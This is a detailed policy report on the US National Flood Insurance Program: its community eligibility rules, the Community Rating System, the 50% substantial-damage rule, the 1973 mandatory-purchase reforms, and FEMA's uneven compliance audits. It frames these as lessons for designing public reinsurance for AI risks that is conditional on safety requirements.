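# US flood insurance's community rules and Community Rating System, and their lessons for public AI reinsurance

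## What the flood programme is and how public insurance can depend on compliance

The National Flood Insurance Program (the flood programme for short) is a US federal scheme that insures buildings and their contents against flood damage. Congress created it in 1968, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it. FEMA may offer the insurance only in communities that have adopted rules for building on flood-prone land and agreed to enforce them. A community is any city, county, town or other body with the power to make such rules. More than 22,000 communities take part. If a community has not joined, or FEMA has suspended it, homeowners there cannot buy a federal flood policy, however safe their houses are.

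### The bargain of 1968

Standard homeowners' policies in the United States do not cover floods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives three reasons for the 1968 Act in *National Flood Insurance Program* (2020): flood damage was growing, property owners could not readily buy flood insurance, and taxpayers were paying for relief after each disaster. Congress found that "many factors have made it uneconomic for the private insurance industry alone" to offer flood cover on reasonable terms. This was still mostly true half a century later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2019).

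Insurance alone would have addressed the second problem but might have worsened the first, because a policy that pays to repair a flooded house also makes the riverside lot next door easier to sell and build on. Congress therefore lets FEMA sell flood insurance only in places that have adopted "adequate land use and control measures" consistent with federal criteria.

Congress did not order any community to join. States and localities control land use in the United States, and the minimum standards that FEMA publishes in federal regulations bind a builder only once a state or local government has written them into its own law. What Congress could do was withhold something that residents wanted. (A reform of 1973 made the offer much harder to refuse, by way of mortgages.)

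### Who insures, who regulates and who buys

FEMA maps the flood risk, sets the premiums and oversees the communities. Private insurance companies sell and service most of the policies on its behalf, but the premiums go into a federal fund, from which FEMA pays the claims.

The community itself regulates development. It adopts FEMA's map into local law, requires a permit for any development in the mapped area and names a floodplain administrator, who may be a building inspector, a planner, an engineer or an outside contractor. After a flood, local officials must decide which buildings are substantially damaged, meaning that repairs would cost at least half of the building's value before the flood. Owners must bring those buildings up to current standards, and the community must ensure that they do.

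The property owner buys the policy and pays the premium. Many owners must carry flood insurance because they have a federally backed mortgage on a house in the mapped high-risk area. Lenders, not FEMA, enforce this requirement.

So the local government must comply, while the property owner is the one insured. With most insurance, the same party does both. A factory owner who removes the sprinklers, for example, pays more for fire cover or loses it. Under the flood programme, a county that approves a house with its floor too low pays none of the resulting claim, which falls on the federal fund. If FEMA suspends the county for such approvals, everyone there loses access to federal flood insurance, including owners who built to the proper height. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026), FEMA can also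 deny cover to an individual property, but only when a state or community has declared that property in violation of its floodplain rules. FEMA cannot refuse cover merely because a house is likely to flood.

### One house on the map

FEMA's flood maps show the special flood hazard area, which is the land with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any given year. For much of this area, the maps also give a base flood elevation, the height that water is expected to reach in a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year.

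Suppose the ground under a house is 100 feet above the map's reference level and the base flood elevation is 104 feet. In the 1% flood, water would stand four feet deep around the walls. If the house is built today, the community must ensure that its lowest occupied floor is at 104 feet or higher, whether it rests on packed earth, columns or raised foundation walls. An older house next door with its floor at 101 feet would have three feet of water inside in the same flood.

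A flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year is usually called a "100-year flood", which makes it sound less likely than it is. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

An owner inside the special flood hazard area needs a permit to build and, with a federally backed mortgage, must buy flood insurance. Neither federal requirement applies a few yards outside the area, though the risk may be almost the same. Premiums also used to depend heavily on the zone, until FEMA introduced a new pricing method, Risk Rating 2.0, which it had fully phased in by April 2023. This method ties each premium to the features of the individual property, as Diane Horn, a flood insurance specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told a House subcommittee in *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties* (2026).

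Some rural flood maps date from the 1980s, and revising one commonly takes three to five years or longer. The maps also leave out some kinds of flooding, including floods from heavy rain far inland. When more than a foot of rain fell on parts of eastern Kentucky in July 2022, only 18% of the buildings hit were in a mapped high-risk zone, according to the Associated Press in *Millions who need flood insurance the most don't have it* (2026). Building rules that apply only inside those zones could have done little for the other buildings, even with perfect local enforcement.

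The programme sells up to $250,000 of cover on a house like the one by the river, and up to $100,000 on its contents. The Associated Press put the typical premium at $1,100 a year, roughly 90% more than five years earlier.

### The gate and the graded discount

The flood programme uses two devices to influence what communities do, and they work differently enough to need separate names.

The first is an eligibility gate, a minimum requirement that a community must meet before its residents can buy any federal cover. A community is either eligible or not, although FEMA can put it on probation before suspending it. The second is a graded discount, the Community Rating System, which FEMA introduced in 1990. Only communities that fully comply with the minimum rules can apply for a grade. Those that go beyond the rules earn their residents a discount on premiums, which rises with the grade in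 steps of 5% up to 45%.

Making flood insurance conditional on minimum rules gives a community no reason to exceed them, and withdrawing the insurance is a drastic step that affects thousands of people who broke no rule. Under the Community Rating System, FEMA can adjust a community's premium discount one step at a time. But the system is voluntary, so a town that ignores it forgoes the discount and keeps its insurance.

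In October 2025 the Community Rating System had 1,504 members, which Horn calculated as 6.6% of participating communities, but more than 72% of all policies were in those places. The remaining communities are subject only to the programme's minimum requirements for participation. It is unclear whether the rating system is still operating normally. Horn testified in late March 2026 that, by local accounts, the contract to administer it had been cancelled earlier that month, and that FEMA had made no information on its status available.

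### Size, debt and legal footing

On 21 March 2026 the programme had 22,745 communities, about 300 more than GAO counted in November 2019. At the end of 2025 it had 4.57 million policies, providing over $1.3 trillion of cover, and it collects about $4.6 billion a year in premiums, fees and surcharges. Although more communities have joined, the number of policies has fallen by roughly 500,000 in five years. The Associated Press found that federal policies cover 2.4% of properties nationwide, while 8.4% are at severe or extreme risk of flooding. The threat of losing federal insurance should count for less in a town where hardly anyone buys it.

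Private insurers are still a small presence, with 643,467 flood policies in May 2026. That month, a presidential council reviewing FEMA recommended moving federal policies to private companies willing to take them. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that this could make floodplain standards harder to enforce, because the government now enforces them by controlling access to federal policies. A resident who can buy equivalent cover privately has less to lose if their community is suspended from the programme.

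Congress meant policyholders' payments to cover nearly all of the programme's costs, with Treasury loans for extreme years. This more or less worked until 2005. The debt had peaked at about $917 million, and the programme had repaid it by 2003. After Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma in 2005, FEMA borrowed $16.6 billion in the 2006 fiscal year alone. The Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026) reports that the programme reached its legal borrowing limit of $30.425 billion in September 2017. The next month, Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt so that FEMA could pay claims from Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. The programme now owes $22.525 billion and may borrow $7.9 billion more. Interest is about $1.7 million a day, which policyholders pay through their premiums. In February 2024, FEMA reported that the programme, as currently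 structured, could not repay the debt within ten years.

Bad storms explain much of this, and so does pricing. Congress told FEMA to charge some owners less than their risk warranted and did not supply money to make up the difference. It also limits premium increases to 18% a year for a main home. GAO has estimated that 95% of policies may not reach full risk-based rates until 2037.

The programme's legal authority is short-lived too. The last long-term authorization ended on 30 September 2017, and Hemenway's *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December* (2026) counts 36 short extensions since. The latest, part of a stopgap spending act signed in September 2026, keeps the programme going no later than 11 December 2026, according to *Division A*, a summary of the act by the Senate Appropriations Committee. At the start of December, lawmakers had enacted none of the twelve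 annual spending bills and were discussing another stopgap, IBTimes UK reported in *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*.

The programme's authority to issue policies sometimes lapses. The longest recent lapse lasted 43 days, during the government shutdown of October and November 2025. FEMA could not sell or renew policies, and its borrowing limit fell to $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?* (2025) notes that some lenders stopped requiring flood insurance during the lapse, and that Congress later restored the authority retroactively. But until then, residents of communities with exemplary enforcement could not buy new federal policies, just like residents of suspended communities. An occasional lapse probably changes little, but frequent lapses would give local officials a reason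 to doubt that compliance keeps insurance available.

### Direct insurance, reinsurance and public backstops

The flood programme is a direct insurer, which means it contracts with the household or business that might flood. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. The insurer bears losses up to a set amount, called the retention, and the reinsurer pays some or all of any losses above that. FEMA buys reinsurance for the flood programme. Its cover for 2025 could have paid up to $757.8 million, but only for a storm that caused at least $7 billion of damage, and no storm that year did. Its first large purchase, $1.042 billion of cover in 2017, paid out in full after Hurricane Harvey.

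A public backstop is a government promise to pay losses that private insurers cannot or will not carry. For example, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, private insurers sell the policies and the government shares the losses if an attack occurs. No attack has ever led to a claim on the programme, as its supporters in the House noted in EIN Presswire's *House Passes Committee Bill to Reauthorize the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*. The flood programme has something like a backstop because it can borrow from the Treasury. These are formally loans, but $16 billion of the debt was cancelled in 2017, and taxpayers bore the loss.

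People who design public cover for extreme losses from AI face a similar choice, because they can make that cover conditional on developers meeting safety requirements. The flood programme has imposed a condition of this kind for more than half a century, so its record shows how officials check compliance and what they do when someone fails to comply.

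## What a community must adopt to join, and why communities join

A city or county that wants federal flood insurance for its residents must apply to FEMA for all the land it governs, including any riverside district where developers are waiting to build. States and Indian tribes can also join if they have the power to adopt and enforce floodplain rules.

### The application and the ordinance

Most of the application is proof that the community can regulate building and intends to. Under the *General Provisions* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the governing body sends FEMA the measure by which it decided to join, citations to the state and local laws that let it control land use, and a copy of its floodplain rules. It estimates the number of people, houses and small businesses in the whole community and in its flood-prone areas. It also promises to consider flood hazards in every official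 decision about the hazard area.

The community must also promise to record the height of the lowest floor of every new or substantially improved building in the special flood hazard area, and to show those records on request. The records give inspectors something to check years after construction. If a building lacks the required elevation certificate, FEMA presumes that it breaks the rules until someone produces one.

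The governing body must also pass a measure naming the floodplain administrator, which may be one official or an agency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), this office must have the "responsibility, authority, and means" to carry out the community's commitments, and a named official must report to FEMA every year or two. But the application does not require the community to state a budget or a number of inspectors, and FEMA largely relies on the community's own assurance that it has the means.

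The floodplain rules are often a single ordinance, though a community can spread them across its zoning law, building code and subdivision rules. The *Criteria for Land Management and Use*, another part of the federal code, requires the rules to be legally enforceable, cover public as well as private land, and override any weaker local law. A community may adopt stricter rules than FEMA's, but it needs FEMA's approval to base them on its own revised version of FEMA's flood data.

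A community must keep its rules current after it joins. Whenever FEMA gives it more detailed flood data, it has six months to adopt rules that match. If it has submitted nothing by the halfway point, FEMA warns it that 90 days remain. At least 30 days before the deadline, FEMA notifies the community and the state in writing and publishes a notice that the community will lose its eligibility. Under *Suspension of community eligibility*, the section of the code that governs this timetable, FEMA cancels the notice if adequate rules arrive in time, and the state can prevent the suspension by enacting rules for the community. Otherwise the community is suspended when the six months end. Six months is short for a local legislature, but FEMA consults communities during the years it takes to revise a map, so they should already expect the new data.

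### Standards that tighten as the data improve

FEMA asks less of a community that it has not yet mapped well. If FEMA has supplied no map, the community must require a permit for all construction, so that officials can check whether each site is likely to flood. On flood-prone sites, builders must anchor new buildings so they cannot float away, use materials that resist water, and keep water out of the wiring and heating equipment. FEMA sets no floor height at this stage because nobody has calculated how high floodwater would rise. Officials must judge whether the site is "reasonably safe from flooding".

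Once FEMA has mapped the special flood hazard area, the community must require a permit for any development inside it, even if the map gives no flood heights. Besides houses, development includes filling, grading, paving, mining, drilling and storing equipment, all of which can obstruct or divert floodwater. If the map gives no heights, officials must seek them from other sources, such as state agencies, and use them where they reasonably can. A developer who proposes more than 50 lots or five acres, whichever is less, must supply base flood elevations with the plans.

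When FEMA itself provides the base flood elevations, the programme's central rule applies in full. The lowest floor of a new house, including any basement, must be at or above the base flood elevation. A shop or office may instead be watertight below that height, if an engineer or architect certifies the design. A raised house may have a garage or storage space underneath, but the walls around that space need openings that let water in, so that it presses equally on both sides. The usual minimum is one square inch of opening for each square foot of enclosed space.

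To protect neighbouring properties, the community must also mark out a floodway where FEMA supplies the necessary data. The floodway is the river channel and as much of the land beside it as the 1% flood needs to pass through. Nobody may build or place fill there unless an engineering analysis shows that flood levels would not rise. The standard is looser outside the floodway. GAO describes the rule as requiring that development not increase the flood hazard on other properties, but the floodway only has to be wide enough to keep the rise within one foot if the rest of the floodplain is filled with development.

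A new house by the river with its floor exactly at the base flood elevation, say 104 feet, could still flood even if every owner obeyed the minimum rules. If other owners filled and built on all the land outside the floodway, the 1% flood could reach 105 feet, a foot above the floor. This is one reason some communities require extra height. GAO found that Harris County, Texas, required two feet above FEMA's level, and Key West, Florida, required one foot.

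The strictest standards apply on exposed coasts, where buildings face waves as well as standing water. New buildings there must be landward of mean high tide and stand on pilings or columns. Builders may not use packed earth to hold them up, because waves can wash it away. The bottom of the lowest horizontal beam must clear the flood level, whereas inland only the lowest floor must. An engineer or architect must certify that the building can withstand wind and water loads at the same time. Any walls below the raised part must be light enough to break away without bringing down the building. Owners also may not alter sand dunes or mangroves in ways that would increase flood damage.

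A community can grant a variance, which is permission to depart from its rules, for example on a small lot among older houses built below the flood level. The applicant must show good cause and exceptional hardship, and the building must not raise flood heights. FEMA sets no absolute test for hardship and leaves the decision to the community, but it can act if it sees a pattern of lax approvals. A variance does not lower the insurance premium. The community must warn the applicant in writing that insuring a building below the base flood elevation may cost up to $25 for every $100 of cover, or $25,000 a year on a $100,000 policy.

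### The 50% rule

All these standards apply to new buildings. An older house can stay as it is until its owner substantially improves it or it suffers substantial damage. FEMA's *SI/SD Desk Reference* (2013) compares this to ordinary zoning practice, in which a building that predates a rule may remain until its owner changes its use or proposes major alterations.

A building is substantially damaged if fully restoring it would cost at least 50% of its market value before the damage, even if the owner plans to repair only part of it. FEMA's *Substantial Damage* (2019) explains that the cause of the damage doesn't matter, so the rule also applies to a house in the hazard area that burns in a kitchen fire. Renovations fall under a matching 50% test, with exceptions for historic buildings and for the minimum work needed to correct safety violations that an inspector has already identified.

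The older house by the river has its floor at 101 feet, three feet too low by current standards. Suppose the building was worth $200,000 before a flood, so the threshold is $100,000. If repairs would cost $90,000, the owner may restore the house as it was, and the next flood of the same height will fill it again. At $110,000, the owner must raise the floor by at least three feet. The outcome depends on estimates of the building's value and the repair cost, and a modest error in either can reverse it.

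| Repair estimate | Estimated value before the flood | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $200,000 | 45% | Restore as it was |
| $110,000 | $200,000 | 55% | Raise the house |
| $95,000, though repairs would really cost $110,000 | $200,000 | 47.5% | Restore as it was |
| $110,000 | $225,000, though the house was really worth $200,000 | 48.9% | Restore as it was |
| $90,000 | $175,000, though the house was really worth $200,000 | 51.4% | Raise the house |

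The house with $110,000 of damage would avoid the requirement if the estimate of repair costs were 10% too low or the valuation were slightly more than 10% too high. The value of the land should not count. If the official mistakenly used a price of $300,000 for the house and lot together, the ratio would drop to 37%.

GAO found that FEMA leaves these estimates to local officials and generally does not assess damage itself, though it gives communities tools for doing so. Right after a flood, a building inspector or planner has to tell neighbours that they cannot simply repair their homes. Most owners will want a ratio below 50%, since raising a house adds to a repair bill they are already struggling to pay. But if a flood substantially damages an insured building, the owner can apply for up to $30,000 on top of the ordinary claim to help meet current standards, so an owner who would like to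 raise the house anyway may welcome the finding.

FEMA's study guide for local officials, in its unit on *Substantial Improvement/Damage*, says that the rule can be difficult to administer, but that applying it is the one time when a community's rules can reduce flood damage to existing buildings. Some communities have made the rule stricter. The Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Substantial Improvement and Substantial Damage* says that a community may set a threshold below 50%, and several communities in Florida add together improvements made over a period of years. If improvements were not added together, the owner of the $200,000 house could spend $80,000 on renovations now and another $80,000 a few years later, and neither project would reach the 50% threshold.

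### Few takers, 1969–73

In 1968 Congress expected subsidised insurance to be enough to persuade communities to join. Residents had few alternatives, since the Mississippi flood of 1927 had financially crippled many of the private companies that sold flood cover early in the century, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How 20th-Century Events Shaped the National Flood Insurance Program* (2016). The federal government offered existing homeowners premiums well below the cost of their risk, and at first it asked little in return. The American Institutes for Research's *A Chronology of Major Events Affecting the National Flood Insurance Program* (2005) records that the first rules required communities only to "take into account" the expected flood height. The government did not require builders to raise or floodproof buildings to that height until April 1973.

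At the end of 1969, four communities had joined, and the programme had sold 16 policies in the entire country.

| Date | Participating communities | Policies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | 4 | 16 | Anderson |
| June 1970 | 158 | 5,500 | Anderson |
| June 1971 | 637 | 75,894 | Anderson |
| June 1972 | 1,174 | 95,123 | Anderson |
| May 1973 | 2,200 | 239,119 | Anderson |
| December 1973 | over 2,850 | 274,000 | American Institutes for Research; *Troubled Waters* |
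| 1978 | 16,116 | – | *Troubled Waters* |

Few communities joined at first, partly because the process was slow. According to Anderson's *The National Flood Insurance Program* (1974), the government had to study each community's risk and set premium rates before anyone there could buy a policy, which usually took nine to twelve months. In December 1969, after Hurricane Camille hit the Gulf Coast, where almost nobody was insured, Congress created an emergency programme that let communities join before the study was done. They could get only limited cover, but the wait usually fell to about three weeks. The number of participating communities rose from four to 158 in six months.

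Even with a faster process, most flood-prone communities stayed out of the programme. Anderson reported that home builders often resisted the land-use rules. Knowles, in *Troubled Waters*, a history of the programme, adds that property interests and towns that wanted tax revenue from new development opposed them too. Towns could also hope for federal disaster relief if a flood came. Joining could even leave uninsured residents worse off, because under the 1968 Act, once insurance had been available for a year, residents who had not bought it lost disaster relief for losses they could have insured. Congress repealed this clause in 1973 because it discouraged communities from joining.

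The programme had achieved little by June 1972, when Tropical Storm Agnes caused about $3 billion of damage, by Anderson's figures, and the programme expected to pay slightly more than $5 million in claims. Wilkes-Barre, perhaps the worst-hit city in Pennsylvania, had two flood policies, and Harrisburg had none. In Rapid City, South Dakota, by contrast, the community had joined and been eligible for over a year, but hardly anyone had bought the insurance. It had 29 policies when a flash flood killed more than 200 people there earlier that month. A council with so few policyholders would have had little to lose by leaving the programme.

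The government cut its subsidised rates by 37.5% in July 1972. Over the following year, the number of participating communities nearly doubled and the number of policies more than doubled, though it is hard to separate the effect of cheaper premiums from the memory of Hurricane Agnes. Most flood-prone communities still had not joined by the end of 1973. The government then estimated that there were about 13,600 flood-prone communities in total, which would put participation at roughly 21%. Knowles uses a total of 21,000, which would put it at about 14%.

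### The Flood Disaster Protection Act of 1973

Congress responded by tying the programme to things people wanted more than flood insurance. The Flood Disaster Protection Act of December 1973 set one requirement for property owners and another for communities.

From 2 March 1974, anyone who wanted federal or federally related finance to buy or build in the special flood hazard area of a participating community had to carry flood insurance. This is now called the mandatory purchase requirement. Federally regulated lenders could not make, increase, extend or renew a loan on property there without flood insurance. Owners also needed it to receive federal disaster aid for construction or rebuilding.

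This requirement applied only in participating communities, so a council could have spared its residents a new expense by staying out. The Act therefore also barred federal finance, including federally supported mortgages, for buying or building in the hazard area of any flood-prone community that did not join. Communities had until 1 July 1975, or a year after being told that they had flood-prone land, whichever was later. The government had to find and notify them by the middle of 1974.

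By 1978 the programme had 16,116 communities, more than five times as many as at the end of 1973. If it had kept gaining around 1,100 a year, as it did just before the Act, it would have reached only about 8,000. No group of communities was exempt from the new rules, so there is no comparison group, and some of the growth surely came from the campaign to identify flood-prone places and tell them about the programme. But cheap insurance, a quicker application and a disastrous flood had brought in fewer than 3,000 communities in five years, so it seems unlikely that the campaign alone brought in the other 13,000.

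These numbers overstate how far building rules had spread. Only 2,818 of the 16,116 communities had moved from the emergency programme to the regular one. The rest, more than four in five, still had limited cover, and most had to meet only the looser standards for places without detailed flood data. *Troubled Waters* also cites a 1976 GAO review, which found that some communities had stayed in the programme for several years without adopting acceptable rules. The government had given communities a strong reason to join before it had the maps or staff to hold them to the full standards.

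### What a community outside the programme loses

Participation remains formally voluntary. A community can leave at any time by passing a measure to withdraw and sending FEMA a certified copy, but it must reapply if it wants to return.

According to the Congressional Research Service, residents of a community outside the programme go without federal flood insurance, have difficulty getting federally backed mortgages, and face obstacles to federal disaster assistance in flood hazard areas. The restrictions on finance apply only in the mapped hazard area, so a family living outside it can still get an ordinary federally backed loan. Federal help with rebuilding in the hazard area is generally barred after a flood, but disaster relief after a tornado is not.

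Private flood insurance solves only part of this problem. An owner in a participating community can satisfy a mortgage lender with a private policy if its cover is at least as broad as the federal one. In a community that has not joined, the same policy would pay for flood damage but would not lift the ban on federal finance, because the ban depends on whether the community participates. Under the federal code, the ban also applies to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders. The growth of private insurance therefore weakens communities' incentive to participate less than it would if they stood to lose only insurance.

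How much a community loses by staying out depends on who lives in its floodplain. In a suburb with thousands of mortgaged houses in the hazard area, many buyers could not get a loan, so owners would struggle to sell and would soon complain to the council. A village with a dozen buildings on mapped land, most of them owned outright, has the least reason to join, because it loses very little by staying out and avoids the work of issuing permits and keeping elevation records. The eligibility rule pushes communities to join only where people need what it withholds, and for most communities since 1973 that has meant mortgages at least as much as insurance.

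## How FEMA checks whether communities enforce the rules

A community that joins the flood programme promises to apply its floodplain rules to every permit it issues. FEMA has checked these decisions afterwards, mainly through community assistance visits. A specialist from FEMA's regional office or from the state spends one to seven days touring the floodplain and going through the permit files.

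### From selection to closure

Until 2019, FEMA aimed to visit every high-risk community once every five years. It judged risk by factors such as a community's size, number of flood policies and number of previously damaged buildings. It had not updated these factors since 2010. Other communities could expect a phone call, training or some other contact, but on no fixed schedule.

GAO compared FEMA's written guidance with local officials' accounts of the visits and found that the visits generally followed it. The specialist first reads about the community and its history in the programme to see where problems are likely. On the tour, the specialist looks for new buildings, major repairs and large developments that might divert floodwater, and lists the sites to look up in the community's files.

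Suppose the tour passes the new house by the river, where the base flood elevation is 104 feet. At the permit office, the specialist asks for the permit and the elevation certificate, which records the height of the finished floor. If the certificate gives 103 feet, the house is in violation. FEMA also presumes a violation if nobody can find the certificate. If many files lack certificates, the community also has a deficiency, FEMA's term for a fault in how a community runs its floodplain programme.

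The specialist has 30 days after the visit to enter the findings in FEMA's database, the Community Information System. Follow-up can take far longer, because the community may have to make an owner raise a house or write a procedure for collecting certificates. The specialist should close the record only when the community has dealt with every problem. If problems persist, the specialist is supposed to consider enforcement action, but FEMA's guidance set no deadline.

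FEMA's lighter check is the community assistance contact, usually a telephone call. The specialist asks how the community manages its floodplain and what it has done about problems already on record, and may decide that the community needs a full visit. A call takes much less time than a visit, but the specialist hears only the local official's account, so the call won't reveal violations the official doesn't know about, such as a floor built a foot too low.

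### Missed visits in Florida and Texas

In its May 2020 audit, GAO examined how often these visits took place in Florida and Texas, whose residents had bought almost half of all federal flood policies. The auditors analysed FEMA's records of visits from January 2008 to July 2019. They also visited 19 communities affected by the 2017 hurricanes, 18 in the two states and one in Louisiana.

The two states had about 1,700 participating communities, according to Scientific American's *Government Watchdog Chides FEMA for Lax Flood Enforcement*. FEMA classified 333 of them as high-risk.

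| January 2008 to July 2019 | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk communities | 156 | 177 |
| FEMA met its five-year goal | 13% | 5% |
| At least one visit, but goal not met | 74% | 64% |
| No visit | 13% | 31% |

On a five-year cycle, each community should have had at least two visits over eleven and a half years, but about 55 high-risk communities in Texas and 20 in Florida had none. GAO got these figures by checking FEMA's full list of high-risk communities in each state, rather than a sample, against FEMA's database, though some of the entries were incomplete.

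FEMA officials explained that disasters pull specialists away to help with recovery, and that states with many participating communities are harder to cover. Staffing was thin everywhere. In 2019 FEMA employed about 120 specialists, and its grants paid for another 130 in the states. The programme had 22,436 communities, or roughly 90 per specialist. To reach all of them every five years, each specialist would have to cover about 18 a year.

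A specialist who did nothing else might manage eighteen visits a year, but specialists also train local officials, follow up on old findings and help after floods. The workload also varied by state. If FEMA had spread the 130 state specialists equally, each state would have had two or three. Texas needed about 35 visits a year to keep up with its high-risk communities.

Florida and Texas may therefore have been worse than a typical state, but the national figures are also low. FEMA had audited 34% of communities in the previous five fiscal years, according to its *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Compliance Audit Program Interim Guidance* (2023). That figure seems to include telephone contacts, because the document counts them as audits when it sorts communities by the date of their last check. In Region 3, which covers the mid-Atlantic states, the share was below 10%, according to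 FEMA's *The Redesigned NFIP Compliance Audit Program* (2024), a set of slides for local officials.

Even when a visit took place, FEMA often did not know the outcome. About a third of the visit records in Florida and Texas stayed open for a year or longer, and 29% in Florida and 23% in Texas stayed open for at least three years. An open record should mean that the community still has a problem to fix, but FEMA headquarters told GAO it was unsure whether violations remained unresolved or specialists had forgotten to close the records.

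GAO found no closing date for 166 Florida records, so it counted them as open until its data ended at the end of July 2019. A specialist may have forgotten to close the file, in which case GAO's figure overstates the delay, or the violation may still have been unresolved, in which case the figure understates it. FEMA officials said staff turnover could produce both kinds of record. A state specialist may leave without closing the file, and a floodplain administrator who leaves may be the only person who knew what the town had agreed to fix.

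### The weeks after a flood

The checks are weakest just after a flood, when local officials have to decide which houses are substantially damaged and so must meet current standards. The FEMA and state staff who would normally inspect a community's work are often busy with the recovery. Owners also soon replace soaked walls and wiring, and after that an inspector can no longer see how much damage there was.

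Local officials described several ways this happens. One community let rebuilding start immediately without permits, and its inspectors then struggled to assess the damage. Officials in two others said insurance adjusters may pay claims before an inspector arrives, which gives owners the money to begin repairs. In eight of the 19 communities GAO visited, officials had trouble finding or keeping enough staff for work such as damage assessments. These communities were probably better run than most, because GAO had picked only members of the Community Rating System, which requires full compliance with the minimum rules.

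A specialist who visits a year or two later can still check a community's records of its damage assessments, but FEMA officials worried that some communities were not keeping these records consistently. FEMA also did not collect the results centrally. When GAO asked how many assessments communities had carried out after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, headquarters spent several months getting information from its regional offices. For Texas, the regional office could offer only an estimate of 27,000 assessments made with FEMA's help, which left out communities that had not asked for help. In August 2019, two years after Harvey, the office expected to need another 12 to 24 months to establish how many Texas properties were substantially damaged.

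FEMA said it did not gather the data itself because it considered the communities to be the owners of the records, had privacy concerns, and did not want to draw staff and money away from disaster relief. These concerns are real, but without the data FEMA could not see which communities were finding suspiciously few substantially damaged houses.

FEMA already had claims payment records that could also have helped. If it pays $130,000 for flood damage to a house worth $200,000, the damage was very likely above the 50% threshold. FEMA does not allow an adjuster's estimate to be the sole basis for declaring substantial damage, but a building inspector could use the payments to decide which houses to look at first. Officials in one group told GAO that federal claims payments in their community exceeded the community's own estimate of what the insured homes were worth, which suggested that they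 had missed some substantially damaged houses.

Communities' access to such data varied. One Texas official said that FEMA had refused to provide it. A Florida official could obtain some claims data, but only if her community did not use it to make substantial damage decisions. FEMA officials acknowledged the confusion and cited the Privacy Act, which allows the agency to share certain data only with organisations that need it for the programme.

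By December 2019, a little over two years after Hurricane Irma, Florida communities had declared about 2,232 properties substantially damaged. Of these, 86% complied with the programme's rules and about 310 did not. The 86% rate is encouraging, but it covers only properties that officials had declared substantially damaged. It leaves out any that they assessed at 48% damaged when the true figure was 55%, and any that they never assessed.

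### Counting buildings that break the rules

In April 2020, a month before GAO published its audit, Christopher Flavelle and John Schwartz of the New York Times used FEMA data to count 112,480 structures nationwide that did not meet the flood programme's rules, according to Planetizen's *Where Cities Flout Flood Protection Rules, Public Still Subsidizes Insurance* (2020). As many as a quarter of a million policies covered such buildings, and these policies had led to more than $1 billion in claims over the previous decade.

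A quarter of a million policies would have been about 5% of the programme's total at the time, but their claims were a smaller share of its costs. Hurricanes Harvey and Irma alone led to almost $10 billion in claims payments, nearly ten times the amount paid for these buildings in a decade. Rule-breaking did not cause all of the $1 billion in claims, since a house with its floor at the required height would also have flooded in some of those storms.

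FEMA can identify a suspect building from paper records alone if they show when it was built, when the community's rules took effect, and how the lowest floor compares with the base flood elevation. A house built in 1995 with its floor two feet below the required height looks like a violation if the community's elevation rule dates from 1980. FEMA's community database also includes a National Violations Tracker, where specialists can log buildings they find during checks.

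Some buildings that look like violations in such records are lawful:

- The community may have granted the owner a variance.
- The building may be a shop or office that is watertight instead of raised.
- FEMA may have raised the base flood elevation after the building went up. A house that met a 104-foot requirement in 1995 would appear two feet too low beside a new map showing 106 feet.
- The building may comply even though its paperwork is missing. The slides for local officials from FEMA include lost records among the typical reasons for violations, along with building without a permit and permits that officials issued by mistake.

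The true number of unlawful buildings could therefore be lower than 112,480, but it could also be much higher. Most properties have no federal flood policy, so FEMA's insurance records may never show that an uninsured house has a low floor. The tracker depends on specialists visiting the right street, and many high-risk communities went years without a visit. The count is good evidence that violations are common, but it cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate because nobody had inspected a representative sample of buildings.

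### The redesigned audit

FEMA began to redesign its checks in the 2020 fiscal year. Its branch chiefs complained that specialists carried out visits inconsistently, mixed inspection with advice, were slow to close visits and struggled to show what the visits achieved. A review by FEMA staff also identified a persistent belief that "FEMA won't do anything" about communities that fail to comply.

FEMA designed a single audit to replace visits and contacts, and it becomes more thorough as problems emerge. The local floodplain administrator first fills in a questionnaire, which does not count towards the score, and the auditor checks the community's ordinance against the federal minimum. The auditor then telephones the administrator and asks a standard list of questions, such as whether officials check the planned floor height before issuing a permit, when they inspect construction, and whether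 they assessed damage after the last flood. A spreadsheet turns the answers into a percentage score, which determines what happens next. FEMA's 2023 guidance gave provisional thresholds for this score.

| Score from the telephone interview | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 60% | Full evaluation, with a tour of the floodplain in person or by video |
| 60% to 80% | Review of sample documents, or a full evaluation |
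| Above 80%, with answers that raise a "red flag" | The auditor may review documents or carry out a full evaluation |
| Above 80%, with no red flags | The audit ends |

The document review covers a sample of permits, variances and elevation certificates. The spreadsheet gives a recommended number of permits and variances to read. Only communities with the most serious problems should reach the full evaluation, which resembles the old visit. FEMA hopes this approach will let it audit 60% of communities every five years.

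This design should reach many small towns that have built little since their last check and may not have heard from FEMA in years. It also relies much more on what local officials say about their own work. Suppose a town's administrator truthfully reports that staff check every floor height, but the staff have been using heights from an outdated map. The auditor may notice this from other questions or from the ordinance. If not, the town could score above 80%, and the audit would end before anyone looked at permit files or houses. A specialist who visited under the old process would have looked at both.

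Even after a full evaluation, the score may show little about the buildings, because violations in completed buildings do not count towards it. Auditors record the violations they find, but a community with good procedures and many floors built too low could still score better than one with poor procedures and few violations. This makes the score a doubtful guide to future flood damage. Some of the staff who tested the new tools wanted these violations to count. FEMA replied in *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Compliance Audit Reports* (2024) that it could not afford to add this under its current contract and would reconsider later.

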